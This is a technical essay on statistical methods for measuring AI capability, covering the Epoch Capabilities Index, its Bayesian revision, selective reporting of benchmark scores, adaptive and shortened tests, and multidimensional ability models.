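Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked 179 AI models through 38 benchmarks. They used the formula

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where capability is their word for ability. The slope depends on how varied the tasks are. If they are all about equally hard, scores climb from near 0% to near 100% over a small range of capability, and the slope is steep. If the benchmark mixes easy and very hard tasks, scores climb slowly.

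The data came from Epoch AI's collection of benchmark results. Epoch ran some of the tests itself with a consistent set-up, and the other results came from outside sources that often used different scaffolds for different AI models. Ho and colleagues dropped every AI model with three or fewer scores, because the remaining models have more benchmarks in common, which makes the benchmarks easier to compare. That left 1,324 scores out of 6,802 possible pairings of an AI model with a benchmark, so about four in five pairings had no score. From these scores they had to estimate 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes, which is about five scores for each unknown.

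Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes with regularized least squares, which minimizes the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores plus a small penalty on extreme values. All capabilities and difficulties start at 0 and all slopes at 1, and the calculation takes a few seconds. To set the scale's zero and unit, they gave WinoGrande, an older test of commonsense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65, o3 had 2.51, the original GPT-4 had 1.60 and Claude 2 had 1.40.

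R² measures the fit as the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for. It averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. These scores were also used in the fit, so predicting them is easier than predicting scores nobody has measured.

A comparison with outside data is more persuasive. METR, which tests AI models on long tasks, estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it can complete at a set success rate. Ho and colleagues took the AI models with both estimates, used about 60% of them to fit a line predicting the logarithm of the time horizon from capability, and checked it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. Linking the benchmarks evidently added information that most single benchmarks lack. The same check would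 be less independent with today's ECI, because its inputs include METR's time horizons.

### Where the predictions miss

A residual is the difference between a model's actual score and its predicted score. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software issues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests models on both images and text, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. Ho and colleagues call these residuals weak evidence that Anthropic optimizes more for code and Google DeepMind more for multimodal tasks.

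The word "weak" seems right, since scaffolds also differ between developers and could produce part of the pattern. Whatever their cause, residuals of this kind affect comparisons between AI models that took different benchmarks. A Claude model with a score on SWE-bench Verified and no score on GeoBench will tend to get a higher capability estimate than the same model with both scores. Even if one number is enough to describe such models, an analyst has to check which benchmarks it came from.

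### Why new benchmarks look too hard

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks was well above the capability of the best AI models. They thought these estimates were probably too high, because few AI models had yet done well on the newest benchmarks. Most scores on those benchmarks lay on the flat bottom of the curve, where a large change in difficulty barely changes the predicted score.

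Suppose the best AI model has a capability of 2.5 and scores 2% on a new benchmark. That score implies a difficulty of 3.5 if the benchmark's slope is 4, or 4.4 if the slope is 2. Both fit the score perfectly, but the difference between them is nearly as large as the capability gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Estimating the slope requires higher scores on the benchmark.

The error also tends to be an overestimate of the benchmark's difficulty. If every AI model so far has scored between 0% and 2%, raising the estimated difficulty moves the predicted scores from nearly zero to even nearer zero, which barely worsens the fit. Lowering it soon produces predictions of 5% or 10%, which fit worse because no AI model has scored that high.

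Mistakes in a benchmark have the same effect. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives an error rate of 40% for the first version of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. An AI model that could solve every problem would have scored only about 60%. Epoch now divides scores on that version by the highest possible score, so a 30% enters the fit as 50%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the second version of Tier 4. An analyst needs scores from strong AI models to re-estimate the benchmark's difficulty, but this score doesn't show how far off the 2025 estimate was, since AI models have also improved.

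### From the paper to the Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI applies the same formula to a data set that Epoch AI keeps updating. Google DeepMind funded the paper, but Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as an independent product. The index began with nearly 40 benchmarks and now covers 59, with published scores for 264 AI models.

Its scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 had 2.65, so a gap of 0.84 equals 20 points and one unit equals 23.8 points. The table converts the paper's capabilities for five other AI models this way. The last column comes from an Epoch AI table that covers AI models released up to August 2026.

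| AI model | Capability in the paper | Converted to the ECI scale | ECI in the later table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 2 | 1.40 | 120.2 | 119.5 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.0 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 136.7 | 137.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 140.7 | 143.0 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 146.7 | 147.1 |

The two fits agree to within 2.5 points, even though Epoch added benchmarks and AI models between them. The fits share much of their data, so their agreement is evidence of stability more than of accuracy.

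Scores have no maximum, and Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* describes the scale as linear, meaning that a gain from 100 to 110 is in theory as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, objects that equal intervals come from the measurement model's assumptions, as they do with IQ. This objection applies to any 2PL scale, and it matters here because the benchmarks' slopes differ. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. To go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, an AI model's index score must rise by about 35 points. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, it must rise by about 13.

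### Choosing among an AI model's scores

Many AI models have several results on the same benchmark because evaluators can change how long a model reasons or which company's servers it runs on. Epoch AI combines only versions with the same name and release date, and takes the highest score on each benchmark to capture the upper end of what each model can do. In earlier data, Epoch listed reasoning settings separately, with entries such as GPT-5 mini (medium) and GPT-5 nano (high).

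Taking an AI model's highest score across settings tends to overstate its performance, because the highest of several noisy results is partly luck. If two settings are equally good and each score has a standard error of 3 percentage points, the higher score will be 1.7 points too high on average. With four settings, it will be 3.1 points too high. This favors AI models that evaluators tested in more settings. The highest scores on different benchmarks may also come from different settings, so the final number may not describe any single configuration that a user could run.

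*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an independent rebuild, treats every reasoning setting as its own test-taker instead. This avoids both problems but leaves fewer scores per test-taker, which weakens the links. Epoch's rule is reasonable for estimating what an AI model can do at its best, but separate entries are better for comparing cost or choosing a setting.

### The Bayesian revision

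Ho and colleagues drew their error bars by changing one capability estimate at a time until the fit became 5% worse. This shows roughly which estimates the data constrain well, but it doesn't give the probability that one AI model is better than another. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, November 4, 2026) replaced the old calculation with one that gives this probability.

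The formula for the expected score is unchanged. What is new is an explicit account of how actual scores scatter around it. Each benchmark has its own noise level s, and the standard deviation of a score is

2s × √(μ(1 − μ))

where μ is the expected score. With s = 0.1, this gives 10 percentage points when the expected score is 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. Ordinary least squares treats a miss of five points the same everywhere. In the new fit, such a miss counts for more near the ceiling than in the middle, and results from noisy benchmarks count for less. The scatter follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1.

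Epoch gives capabilities and difficulties wide, flat priors, while the benchmarks' slopes and noise levels share priors whose spread is estimated from the data. It uses MCMC to draw thousands of plausible combinations of parameter values, then reports each AI model's average capability with a 90% interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. It rescales every draw to keep the two anchors at 130 and 150. The anchors therefore have no uncertainty of their own, and every other interval is relative to them.

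An analyst can compare two AI models by calculating the share of draws in which one has the higher capability. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. These probabilities assume that the formula holds and that the scores are a fair record. The scores changed by only about 1 point on average for AI models stronger than GPT-4.

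The revision also tightened the entry rule. An AI model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after correcting for guessing and faulty items. Once it qualifies, all of its scores count. Scores in this range are more informative. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified version of the index, in which a score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4.

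A beta distribution can't produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch replaces scores of 0% with 0.1% and scores of 100% with 99.9%. Tim H (2026) criticized this step in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The fit uses the log odds of each score, which are 6.9 for 99.9% but 4.6 for 99%, so replacing 100% with 99% instead would noticeably change how a perfect score affects the fit. The choice matters most for the strongest AI models, which have the most scores near the top. For example, OpenAI reports 100% for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, one of the benchmarks in the index. Refitting with several cut-offs and publishing the range of results would show how much they depend on this choice.

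### Current scores

Claude Fable 5.2 set the record with a score of 174 when Anthropic released it on November 9, 2026. The previous high was GPT-6 Astra's 169. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names Fable 5.2 and a later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as the top two models on the index. In October, before the Bayesian change, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave Gemini 4 Argon a score of 166, the same as Claude Fable 5.1.

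Epoch refits everything together whenever new results arrive, so an AI model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again. Small differences between scores from different dates therefore mean little. GPT-6 Astra's score was 166 when Lee first described its results in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and it had risen to 169 by November. New data and the new method may both have contributed to the rise.

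Scores are much less certain for weak or little-tested AI models. In the table that runs to August 2026, which predates the Bayesian change, Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6, with a 90% interval of 158.9 to 164.7. StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B, a small AI model from 2023, scored 54.3, with an interval of 32.6 to 71.8. Intervals can also be lopsided. Qwen3-Max scored 143.8, with an interval of 140.5 to 157.8, so the data nearly ruled out a much lower score but not a much higher one. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* that it prioritizes testing leading AI models and covers smaller ones less evenly.

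### Scores that developers leave out

None of these intervals allows for selective reporting. Suppose an AI model's true capability is 150 and it takes five benchmarks, each with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. It scores 60%, 55%, 50%, 45% and 40%, which together give an estimate of 150. If its developer publishes only the best three scores, the estimate rises to 152, and with only the best two it rises to 153. The interval would widen because there are fewer scores, but its center would be too high.

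Some omissions are harmless. A developer may skip FrontierMath for a small AI model because any AI model of that general level would score close to zero. The AI model's other scores already show its level, so the missing score adds no bias.

Selective reporting can also distort the capability estimates of AI models whose developers withheld nothing. If developers publish only surprisingly good results on a benchmark, the benchmark looks easier than it is, and the estimate for an AI model that an independent evaluator ran on it will be too low. The size of the error depends on how much of the benchmark's data came from developers.

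Readers can rarely tell from a missing score why it is missing. According to an October 2026 EconoTimes article, OpenAI reported no result for GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. OpenAI may have had a disappointing score, no score, or some other reason not to publish one.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers may report only their best results, and that relying on these alone could bias the index. Epoch mainly addresses this by running its own tests and collecting scores from independent leaderboards, both of which report results whatever the outcome. It runs 13 of the 59 benchmarks itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards, and uses developer-reported scores for the other 14. Most of those 14 are older tests such as HellaSwag, MMLU and WinoGrande, so selective reporting is likely to matter more for AI models from 2023 than for current ones, whose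 most informative scores come from newer benchmarks. Using these other sources reduces the selection problem but doesn't remove it, because evaluators also choose which AI models to run and may leave out expensive ones.

### Scores from different test conditions

The same AI model can score very differently on one benchmark depending on the software used to run it. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, with the benchmark organizer's standard software and 99.9% with a different adapter. OpenAI's announcement gives the 99.9% score. ARC-AGI-3 is not part of the ECI, but a rule that takes each model's highest score would select the 99.9%.

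A less extreme case involves GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions included in the index. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs, with a margin of 3 percentage points, and attributed the difference to test settings. The questions have four options, so correcting for guessing lowers the two results to 53% and 40%. If the benchmark's slope lies between those of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, the corrected results imply capabilities about 3 to 7 points apart. The AI model's other scores would reduce the effect, but the advantage does not average out if one developer's results all come from more favorable set-ups.

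A fit can correct for such differences if some AI models have both kinds of result on the same benchmark. The analyst adds a term for the source of each score:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty + bonus))

The bonus is 0 for independent tests. For developers' tests, the fit estimates it from pairs like the two GPQA Diamond results. Using one bonus for all developers would be crude because their practices differ, but estimating a separate one for each would require many more pairs. The highest-score rule makes this correction harder because it discards the lower score in each pair.

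### Testing how much the missing scores matter

An analyst can't recover withheld results from the published ones alone, but can test how much a conclusion depends on them. For example, the analyst can fill in each score that seems to have been withheld with a value 5 or 10 points below the predicted one, then refit the statistical model. If AI model A still ranks above AI model B, the ranking is fairly safe, but if a few such scores reverse it, the published results don't support it.

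Another test is to refit without any developer-reported scores. Estimates for recent AI models should change little if selective reporting is mild. Older AI models may lose the scores that link them to the others, since much of their record comes from developers' reports, and they could drop out of the fit or get very wide intervals. It also helps to leave out one benchmark at a time. If the estimates for a whole group of AI models then shift a lot, the group's position depends on the link that benchmark provided.

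The best remedy is for evaluators to choose the benchmarks and settings before they see any results, run every AI model on all of those benchmarks, and publish every score. Then whether a score is missing can't depend on what it would have been. A few benchmarks of medium difficulty, run the same way on old and new AI models, would put the other scores on a common scale more reliably than a larger number of scores that developers chose to announce.

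## Estimating a new AI model's ability from few questions

Running one AI model on Stanford's HELM tests takes over 4,000 GPU hours, or costs more than $10,000 in fees, according to *tinyBenchmarks* (Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024). An evaluator who has already calibrated the items on other AI models can avoid most of this cost because the difficulty and discrimination of each item are known. Answers to a few dozen well-chosen items may then be enough to place a new AI model on the same scale.

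### How much one answer reveals

Statisticians use Fisher information to measure how much an answer reveals about ability. For a 2PL item it is

a² × P × (1 − P)

where a is the item's discrimination and P is the AI model's chance of success. The formula comes from squaring the slope of the success curve, which is a × P × (1 − P), and dividing by the variance of the answer, which is P × (1 − P). As with the Rasch formula, information is highest when P is one half.

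| Gap between ability and difficulty | Information if a = 1 | Information if a = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.250 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.420 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.010 |

Items with high discrimination are much more informative than ordinary items when their difficulty is close to the AI model's ability, but less informative once the two differ by two units or more.

The standard error of an ability estimate is at best 1 divided by the square root of the total information, so a standard error of 0.3 requires total information of about 11.1. Reaching that takes about 44 items whose difficulty matches the AI model's ability if their discrimination is 1, or about 11 if it is 2. If the items have a discrimination of 1 but are all three units too easy, it takes about 246.

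### The adaptive loop

In adaptive testing, the evaluator chooses each item according to the answers so far:

1. Start with a guess at the ability, usually the average of earlier AI models.
2. Find the unused item with the most information at that ability.
3. Run the AI model on the item and score the answer.
4. Re-estimate the ability from all the answers so far, with the item properties held fixed.
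5. Stop if the standard error is small enough or the budget has run out. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Suppose every item has a discrimination of 1, and the evaluator's prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first item has a difficulty of 0. A right answer raises the estimate to 0.40, so the next item has a difficulty of 0.4. Another right answer raises the estimate to 0.74. The AI model then fails an item of difficulty 0.7, and the estimate falls to 0.44. Over these three items, the standard error falls from 1 to 0.76. The prior provides as much information as four well-matched items, so the standard error would reach 0.3 after about 40 such items, compared with 44 without the prior.

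Without a prior, an AI model's estimated ability after one right answer would be infinite. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which covers medical questions, uses a prior for this reason. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) instead gives every AI model the same ten questions before choosing questions adaptively, and leaves out AI models that get everything wrong. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses adaptive testing on AI models still in training.

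The stopping rule depends on the standard error, and *BayesAME* (2026) warns that existing methods often misjudge the remaining uncertainty. One likely cause is that the usual formula treats the estimated item properties as exact. The loop favors items with high estimated discrimination, but those estimates are partly high by chance. Even with priors, the top items in the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues kept only about 70% of their estimated discrimination with other AI models. If 11 items have an estimated discrimination of 2 but a real one of 1.4, the evaluator will stop at a reported standard error of 0.30 when the real standard error is about 0.43.

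### Fixed short tests

An evaluator can also give every AI model the same short test. Two projects from 2024, tinyBenchmarks and metabench, are the usual starting points.

For tinyBenchmarks, Polo and colleagues used results from 395 AI models on several benchmarks and from fewer models on others. They grouped items with similar estimated properties and picked one item near the center of each group, which gave 100 items per benchmark. Each item counts in proportion to the size of its group.

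They also used the measurement model to predict results on the items they had skipped. Suppose an AI model gets 70 of 100 items right, and its estimated ability implies that it would get 64% of the benchmark's other 900 right on average. Its estimated score is (70 + 576) / 1,000, or 64.6%. This estimate will be biased if the measurement model fits badly, so the final method averages it with the weighted score on the 100 items, giving the weighted score more influence when the test is longer. On MMLU, which has about 14,000 items, the average error was about 2 percentage points. With 100 random items, the average error would be almost 4 points for an AI model that gets 65% right.

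In *metabench*, Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024) used results from more than 5,000 AI models to reduce six benchmarks from a combined 28,632 items to 858. They first cut each benchmark to 350 items by trying many random subsets. Then they divided the ability range into bands and took the most informative item in each. The short test reproduced the average score across the six benchmarks with a typical error of 0.58 points, compared with 0.80 for the best of 10,000 random subsets of the same size.

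A fixed test has to suit every AI model, so many of its items will be too easy or too hard for any particular one. If the items have a discrimination of 1 and difficulties spread evenly from −3 to 3, an AI model in the middle of that range needs about 74 items for a standard error of 0.3, and one at the top needs about 134. An adaptive test needs about 44 for either model if the bank has enough items at both levels.

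Fixed tests are more convenient than adaptive ones, though, because the evaluator can run all the items at once and others can repeat the same test. An adaptive version of tinyBenchmarks was more accurate on MMLU but took over five minutes to run, while the adjustment for skipped items takes seconds. That delay hardly matters if each item is an hour-long programming task, but having to run the tasks one after another might matter.

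A short public test is also easy to memorize. When Kipnis and colleagues trained three small AI models on one version of metabench, the models' scores rose by 5.8 to 8.1 points on that version but by only 0.4 to 3.3 points on a second version with different items.

### Predicting difficulty from an item's text

An adaptive test needs a large bank of calibrated items, and calibrating a new item normally means running many AI models on it. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) instead tried to predict a new item's difficulty from its text. They call this amortized calibration because the work of building the predictor is spread over all later items.

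The researchers used 22 datasets, 172 AI models and the Rasch formula. A language model, Llama-3-8B, converted each question and a short description of its dataset into a list of 4,096 numbers. A linear formula then turned the list into a difficulty, and the researchers adjusted its weights until the difficulties best explained the recorded answers. The linear formula can then estimate a new question's difficulty from its text and dataset description, without any recorded answers to that question.

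The predicted difficulties explained held-out answers about as well as difficulties estimated in the usual way. This is good evidence that the predictions work for new questions that resemble old ones. There is less evidence for other kinds of task. The 2026 measurement roadmap by Truong and colleagues cites a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and measured difficulty for school reading questions, but describes the approach as untested on multi-step reasoning and interactive tasks.

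The 2025 study also found that adaptive tests needed 53% fewer questions on average than tests with randomly selected questions, and up to 86% fewer, to reach a reliability of 0.95. (Reliability is 1 minus the ratio of the average error variance to the variance of the estimated abilities.) But the 200 test-takers were simulated, so the comparison couldn't show what happens when real AI models depart from the Rasch formula. The roadmap describes a reading test taken by real pupils that reached a reliability of 0.9 with 75 adaptive items, 40% fewer than the 125 needed with random selection.

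On AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, the simulated adaptive test needed only 31 questions to reach 95% reliability. That seems too few if the abilities have a standard deviation of 1, as Truong and colleagues specified. A question in a Rasch model provides at most 0.25 units of information, so 31 questions leave a standard error of at least 0.36. Reaching 95% reliability should take at least 76 questions. The simulated abilities may have been more spread out than intended.

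Their most convincing result with real AI models doesn't depend on adaptive selection. For each dataset, they scored an AI model left out of calibration on 50 easy sets and 50 hard sets of 100 questions each. Its average score was higher on the easy sets, while the Rasch estimates stayed close to the ability measured on the full dataset.

### Predicting performance on unseen tasks

Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, judged short tests by how well they predict an AI model's performance on tasks it has not attempted. They built WILD, a dataset that records how each of 65 AI models responded to each of 109,564 items from 163 tasks. In each of 20 random splits, they calibrated on 55 of the AI models and treated the other 10 as new. They gave each new AI model a few items from some of the tasks, then predicted its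 accuracy on 112 other tasks.

The best method combined adaptive selection with a measurement model with three abilities instead of one. Its average error was just under 7 percentage points after 16 items and just under 6 after 128, so the last 112 items reduced the error by only about 1 point. Part of the remaining error is unavoidable, because each task's accuracy was measured on only 128 items. For an AI model with a 50% chance on every item, even a perfect prediction of its true accuracy would differ from the measured accuracy by about 3.5 points on average.

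Items also differ greatly in cost. With GPT-4o, an average item from one table-reading task cost 60 times as much as a question about world religions. When Krumdick and colleagues chose items by information per token (the unit of text that AI providers charge for), they needed 22,000 tokens instead of 141,000 to reach a 7-point error. Choosing the cheapest items worked much worse, because many of them provide little information about ability.

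They also tested the easier problem of predicting an AI model's accuracy on other items from the same task. The table gives each method's average error in percentage points with its best way of choosing items.

| Method | 16 items | 128 items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2PL with the most informative items | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Rasch | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| Linear regression | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| Average score, adjusted towards earlier AI models' average | 8.5 | 4.1 |

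The choice of method makes a difference of about 3 points with 16 items, but less than 1 point with 128.

The main WILD results exclude AI models that reason at length before answering. A small follow-up with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16 tasks found no significant loss of accuracy when it reasoned. The random splits are a more serious limit, because they meant the "new" AI models were generally no stronger than those used for calibration.

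### New AI models that are stronger than the old ones

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 11 methods of estimating a new AI model's benchmark score from at most 50 items, using 19 benchmarks. When the old and new AI models were drawn at random from the same group, the method behind tinyBenchmarks had errors 30% smaller than those of the plain average of a random sample, and fitting a regression to a random sample had errors 37% smaller. But evaluators most want to test new AI models that may be better than all earlier ones. When the new AI models were stronger than all those used for fitting, most of the methods failed to beat the plain average.

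Part of the reason is that nobody can calibrate an item that every earlier AI model failed. Krumdick and colleagues assume that a new AI model will fail such an item too. This assumption works well among similar AI models. But suppose every earlier AI model failed the same fifth of a benchmark's items, and a new one solves half of them. Its predicted score will be 10 percentage points too low, even if every other prediction is exact.

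Polo and colleagues anticipated this problem and recommended regularly updating the items and their estimated properties. When they tested newer AI models, the error on MMLU was still only about 2 points, but those models all came out between December 30 and January 18. A larger jump in ability would be a harder test.

One method in the study by Zhang and colleagues, augmented inverse propensity weighting, did beat the plain average for stronger AI models, though by less as the gap grew. The evaluator runs the new AI model on a random sample of items, then uses earlier AI models' answers to predict its result on every item. Suppose the new model gets 80% on 50 of 1,000 items, and the predictions average 80% for those 50 but 76% for the rest. The sample was apparently about 4 points too easy, so the method lowers the estimate to 76.2%. If all the predictions are too low by the same amount,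 the estimate doesn't change, because the method uses only the difference between the two predicted averages.

Adaptive tests fail in a related way when the bank has no hard questions. Suppose the hardest questions have a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1, and a new AI model correctly answers all 30 that it is given. With the prior used earlier, its estimated ability is 3.1, whether its true ability is 5 or 8. The usual 95% interval, 2.1 to 4.1, contains neither value. In the AIR-Bench simulation, adaptive selection reached the target with a bank of 5,236 questions but never with a bank of 50.

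Adding harder items would help, but evaluators would need to estimate their difficulty. Predicting it from the items' text could provide a first estimate, although the predictor has learned only from what earlier AI models found difficult. Truong and colleagues also trained a language model to write questions of a chosen difficulty. The questions came close to their targets, but only as measured by the same predictor. In a separate check, abilities estimated from original and generated AIR-Bench questions correlated at 0.81, though this covered only eight AI models outside the calibration set. Until some AI models can solve the new items, an evaluator should report a result at the top of the bank as a lower limit on ability.

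### Reproducing the old score

Both tinyBenchmarks and metabench are meant to reproduce a full benchmark's score, so an accurate short version also reproduces the benchmark's faults. If wrong answer keys lower strong AI models' scores by 5 points on the full benchmark, they will lower the estimates by about the same amount. An AI model that has memorized the benchmark will also keep its advantage.

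Selecting a benchmark's best questions can't add information that the full benchmark lacks. If nearly all of its 10,000 questions are too easy for the strongest AI models, the best 100 contain less information about those models than the full set does, so the shorter test costs less to run but separates the models no better.

WILD partly avoids this problem by using unseen tasks as the standard. But most of those tasks are short and have clear right answers, so accurate predictions on them are evidence of an ability shared across such benchmarks. That ability may not extend to week-long projects.

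### When random sampling is good enough

For many purposes, a few hundred random items are enough. If an AI model gets 70% right on 400 random items from a large benchmark, its score has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. With 1,000 items, the standard error falls to about 1.4 points. Random sampling needs no calibration and remains valid however strong the AI model is.

Giving every AI model the same sample also makes comparisons more precise. If two AI models each score about 70% and their results differ on a fifth of the items, the gap between their scores has a standard error of 2.2 points when they answer the same 400 items, and 3.2 points when they answer separate samples of that size.

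Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, compared random sampling with more elaborate methods on 70 benchmarks. With a tenth of the items, random samples missed by an average of 3.2 points on text benchmarks, and tinyBenchmarks by 3.3. However, the main comparison used results from only five earlier AI models, far too few for item response theory. In separate tests, they used one group of AI models to choose items and a different group to measure the average error, in percentage points:

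| Method | Weaker to stronger | Older to newer | Different model families |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 2.02 | 2.01 | 1.97 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 2.46 | 2.27 | 2.20 |
| BestRand | 1.74 | 1.73 | 1.70 |

BestRand, their own method, is designed to avoid the occasional bad sample. The same items tend to be easy for different AI models, so an unusually easy sample raises all their scores together, and testing more models doesn't average out the error. BestRand runs five earlier AI models on a random pool four times the size of the intended test. It then draws 128 random subsets from the pool and keeps the one on which those five models score closest to their averages for the whole pool. This precaution takes little extra work when a single sample will be used for a long time.

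Selecting items carefully is worthwhile when each item is expensive, the budget is a few dozen items, and the calibration included many AI models both weaker and stronger than the new one. A measurement model is also useful when AI models have to answer different items.

For a new AI model that may be the strongest yet, an evaluator can add about 100 random items to the adaptive test. Suppose the ability estimate predicts a score of 65% on the random items, but the AI model scores 80%. The gap is about three standard errors, so the calibration probably doesn't fit this AI model, and the random sample is more reliable for estimating its score on the full set of items.

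## Deciding how many abilities to estimate

The formulas so far give each AI model a single ability, which assumes that AI models differ along one dimension. If model A has a higher ability than model B, A has a better chance than B on every item with positive discrimination. B can still do better on some items by luck, but it can't be reliably stronger in any subject.

Suppose we estimate a single ability for each of two models. Model A gets 80% of mathematics items and 60% of law items right, and model B gets 60% and 80%. They tie on a benchmark with equal numbers of mathematics and law items. If four-fifths of the items are mathematics, A scores 76% and B 64%, and a one-ability fit will rank A higher. An analyst who sees only the ability estimates can't tell that a benchmark made mostly of law items would reverse the order.

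### A formula with several abilities

Multidimensional item response theory gives each test-taker a list of abilities. With two, the chance of a correct answer is

σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the abilities, a₁ and a₂ are the item's weights on them, and d is higher for easier items. If a₂ is 0, this is the 2PL, with d equal to −a₁b.

The formula is compensatory, meaning that strength in one ability can offset weakness in another. If an item has both weights equal to 1 and d equal to −2, an AI model with abilities of 1 and 1 has a 50% chance of success, and so does one with abilities of 4 and −2, because only the total counts. This is reasonable if there are two ways to solve the item, such as recalling a result or deriving it, but less reasonable for a geometry problem written in Welsh, which an AI model must both read and solve. For such items an analyst can multiply two chances,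 σ(θ₁) × σ(θ₂), which gives the first AI model 53% and the second 12%. This product is harder to fit, so the compensatory formula is more common. Cognitive diagnosis models can also express such requirements, using skills fixed in advance by a Q-matrix.

### Why the names of abilities are interpretations

The answers don't determine which abilities the formula should contain. Suppose an AI model has a mathematics ability of 3 and a law ability of 1, and an item has weights of 1 and 0.5. An analyst could instead describe the AI model by the average of its two abilities, which is 2, and half the difference between them, which is 1. The item's new weights are the sum and the difference of the old ones, 1.5 and 0.5, and the weighted sum of the abilities is 3.5 under both descriptions.

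| Description | AI model's abilities | Item's weights | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics and law | 3 and 1 | 1 and 0.5 | 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 |
| General level and lean towards mathematics | 2 and 1 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 |

The totals match for every AI model and every item, so both descriptions predict the same answers, even though only one includes a general ability. Statisticians call changing from one description to the other a rotation, because it turns the axes on which they plot the abilities (here it also changes the units).

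Analysts call an ability found this way a factor. They pick a rotation by rule, usually one that makes each benchmark depend mainly on one factor. The varimax rule keeps the factors uncorrelated, and the oblimin rule lets them correlate. Analysts name each factor after the benchmarks that depend on it most. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they "eyeballed" their names. In *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), two language models proposed the names.

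Even the direction of an axis is arbitrary. *BenchMIRT* (2026), an analysis by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), found an ability it named "safety", and scores on most of the jailbreak benchmarks correlate with it at about −0.9. The correlation is presumably negative only because the axis is reversed.

### Choosing the number

An analyst usually starts with the correlations between benchmarks. If all the scores reflect one ability, AI models that do well on one benchmark should tend to do well on the others, and they generally do. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compared 591 language models on 12 tests and found that every pair of tests correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for human intelligence tests. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found an average correlation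 of 0.79 among 12 benchmarks on a leaderboard from July 2026.

Factor analysis then looks for a few factors that would reproduce those correlations. More factors always reproduce them better, so the analyst needs a rule for when to stop. The Kaiser rule keeps every factor that explains more variance than the average benchmark contributes, but it keeps too many factors when there are few AI models. *From Benchmarks to Skills* arrived at eight factors partly by this rule, using 60 AI models and 44 benchmarks, but the rule would keep about 18 factors from a table of random numbers that size. Parallel analysis is stricter because it keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size.

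Parallel analysis found one factor in both Zhu's data and Ilić and Gignac's. But a one-factor model may still reproduce the correlations badly. In the 591-model study, it scored 0.81 on a fit index where 0.95 is the usual standard. Ilić and Gignac had planned to test a structure with four narrower abilities under a general one, but it produced negative variances, which are impossible. They settled on a general factor, a narrower factor for knowledge and reading, and extra links between three pairs of similar tests. The general factor then accounted for 66% of the variance in scores. Because they adjusted the structure after seeing the data, its good fit is weak evidence for the details. The evidence for a strong general factor is better, since the high correlations alone imply it.

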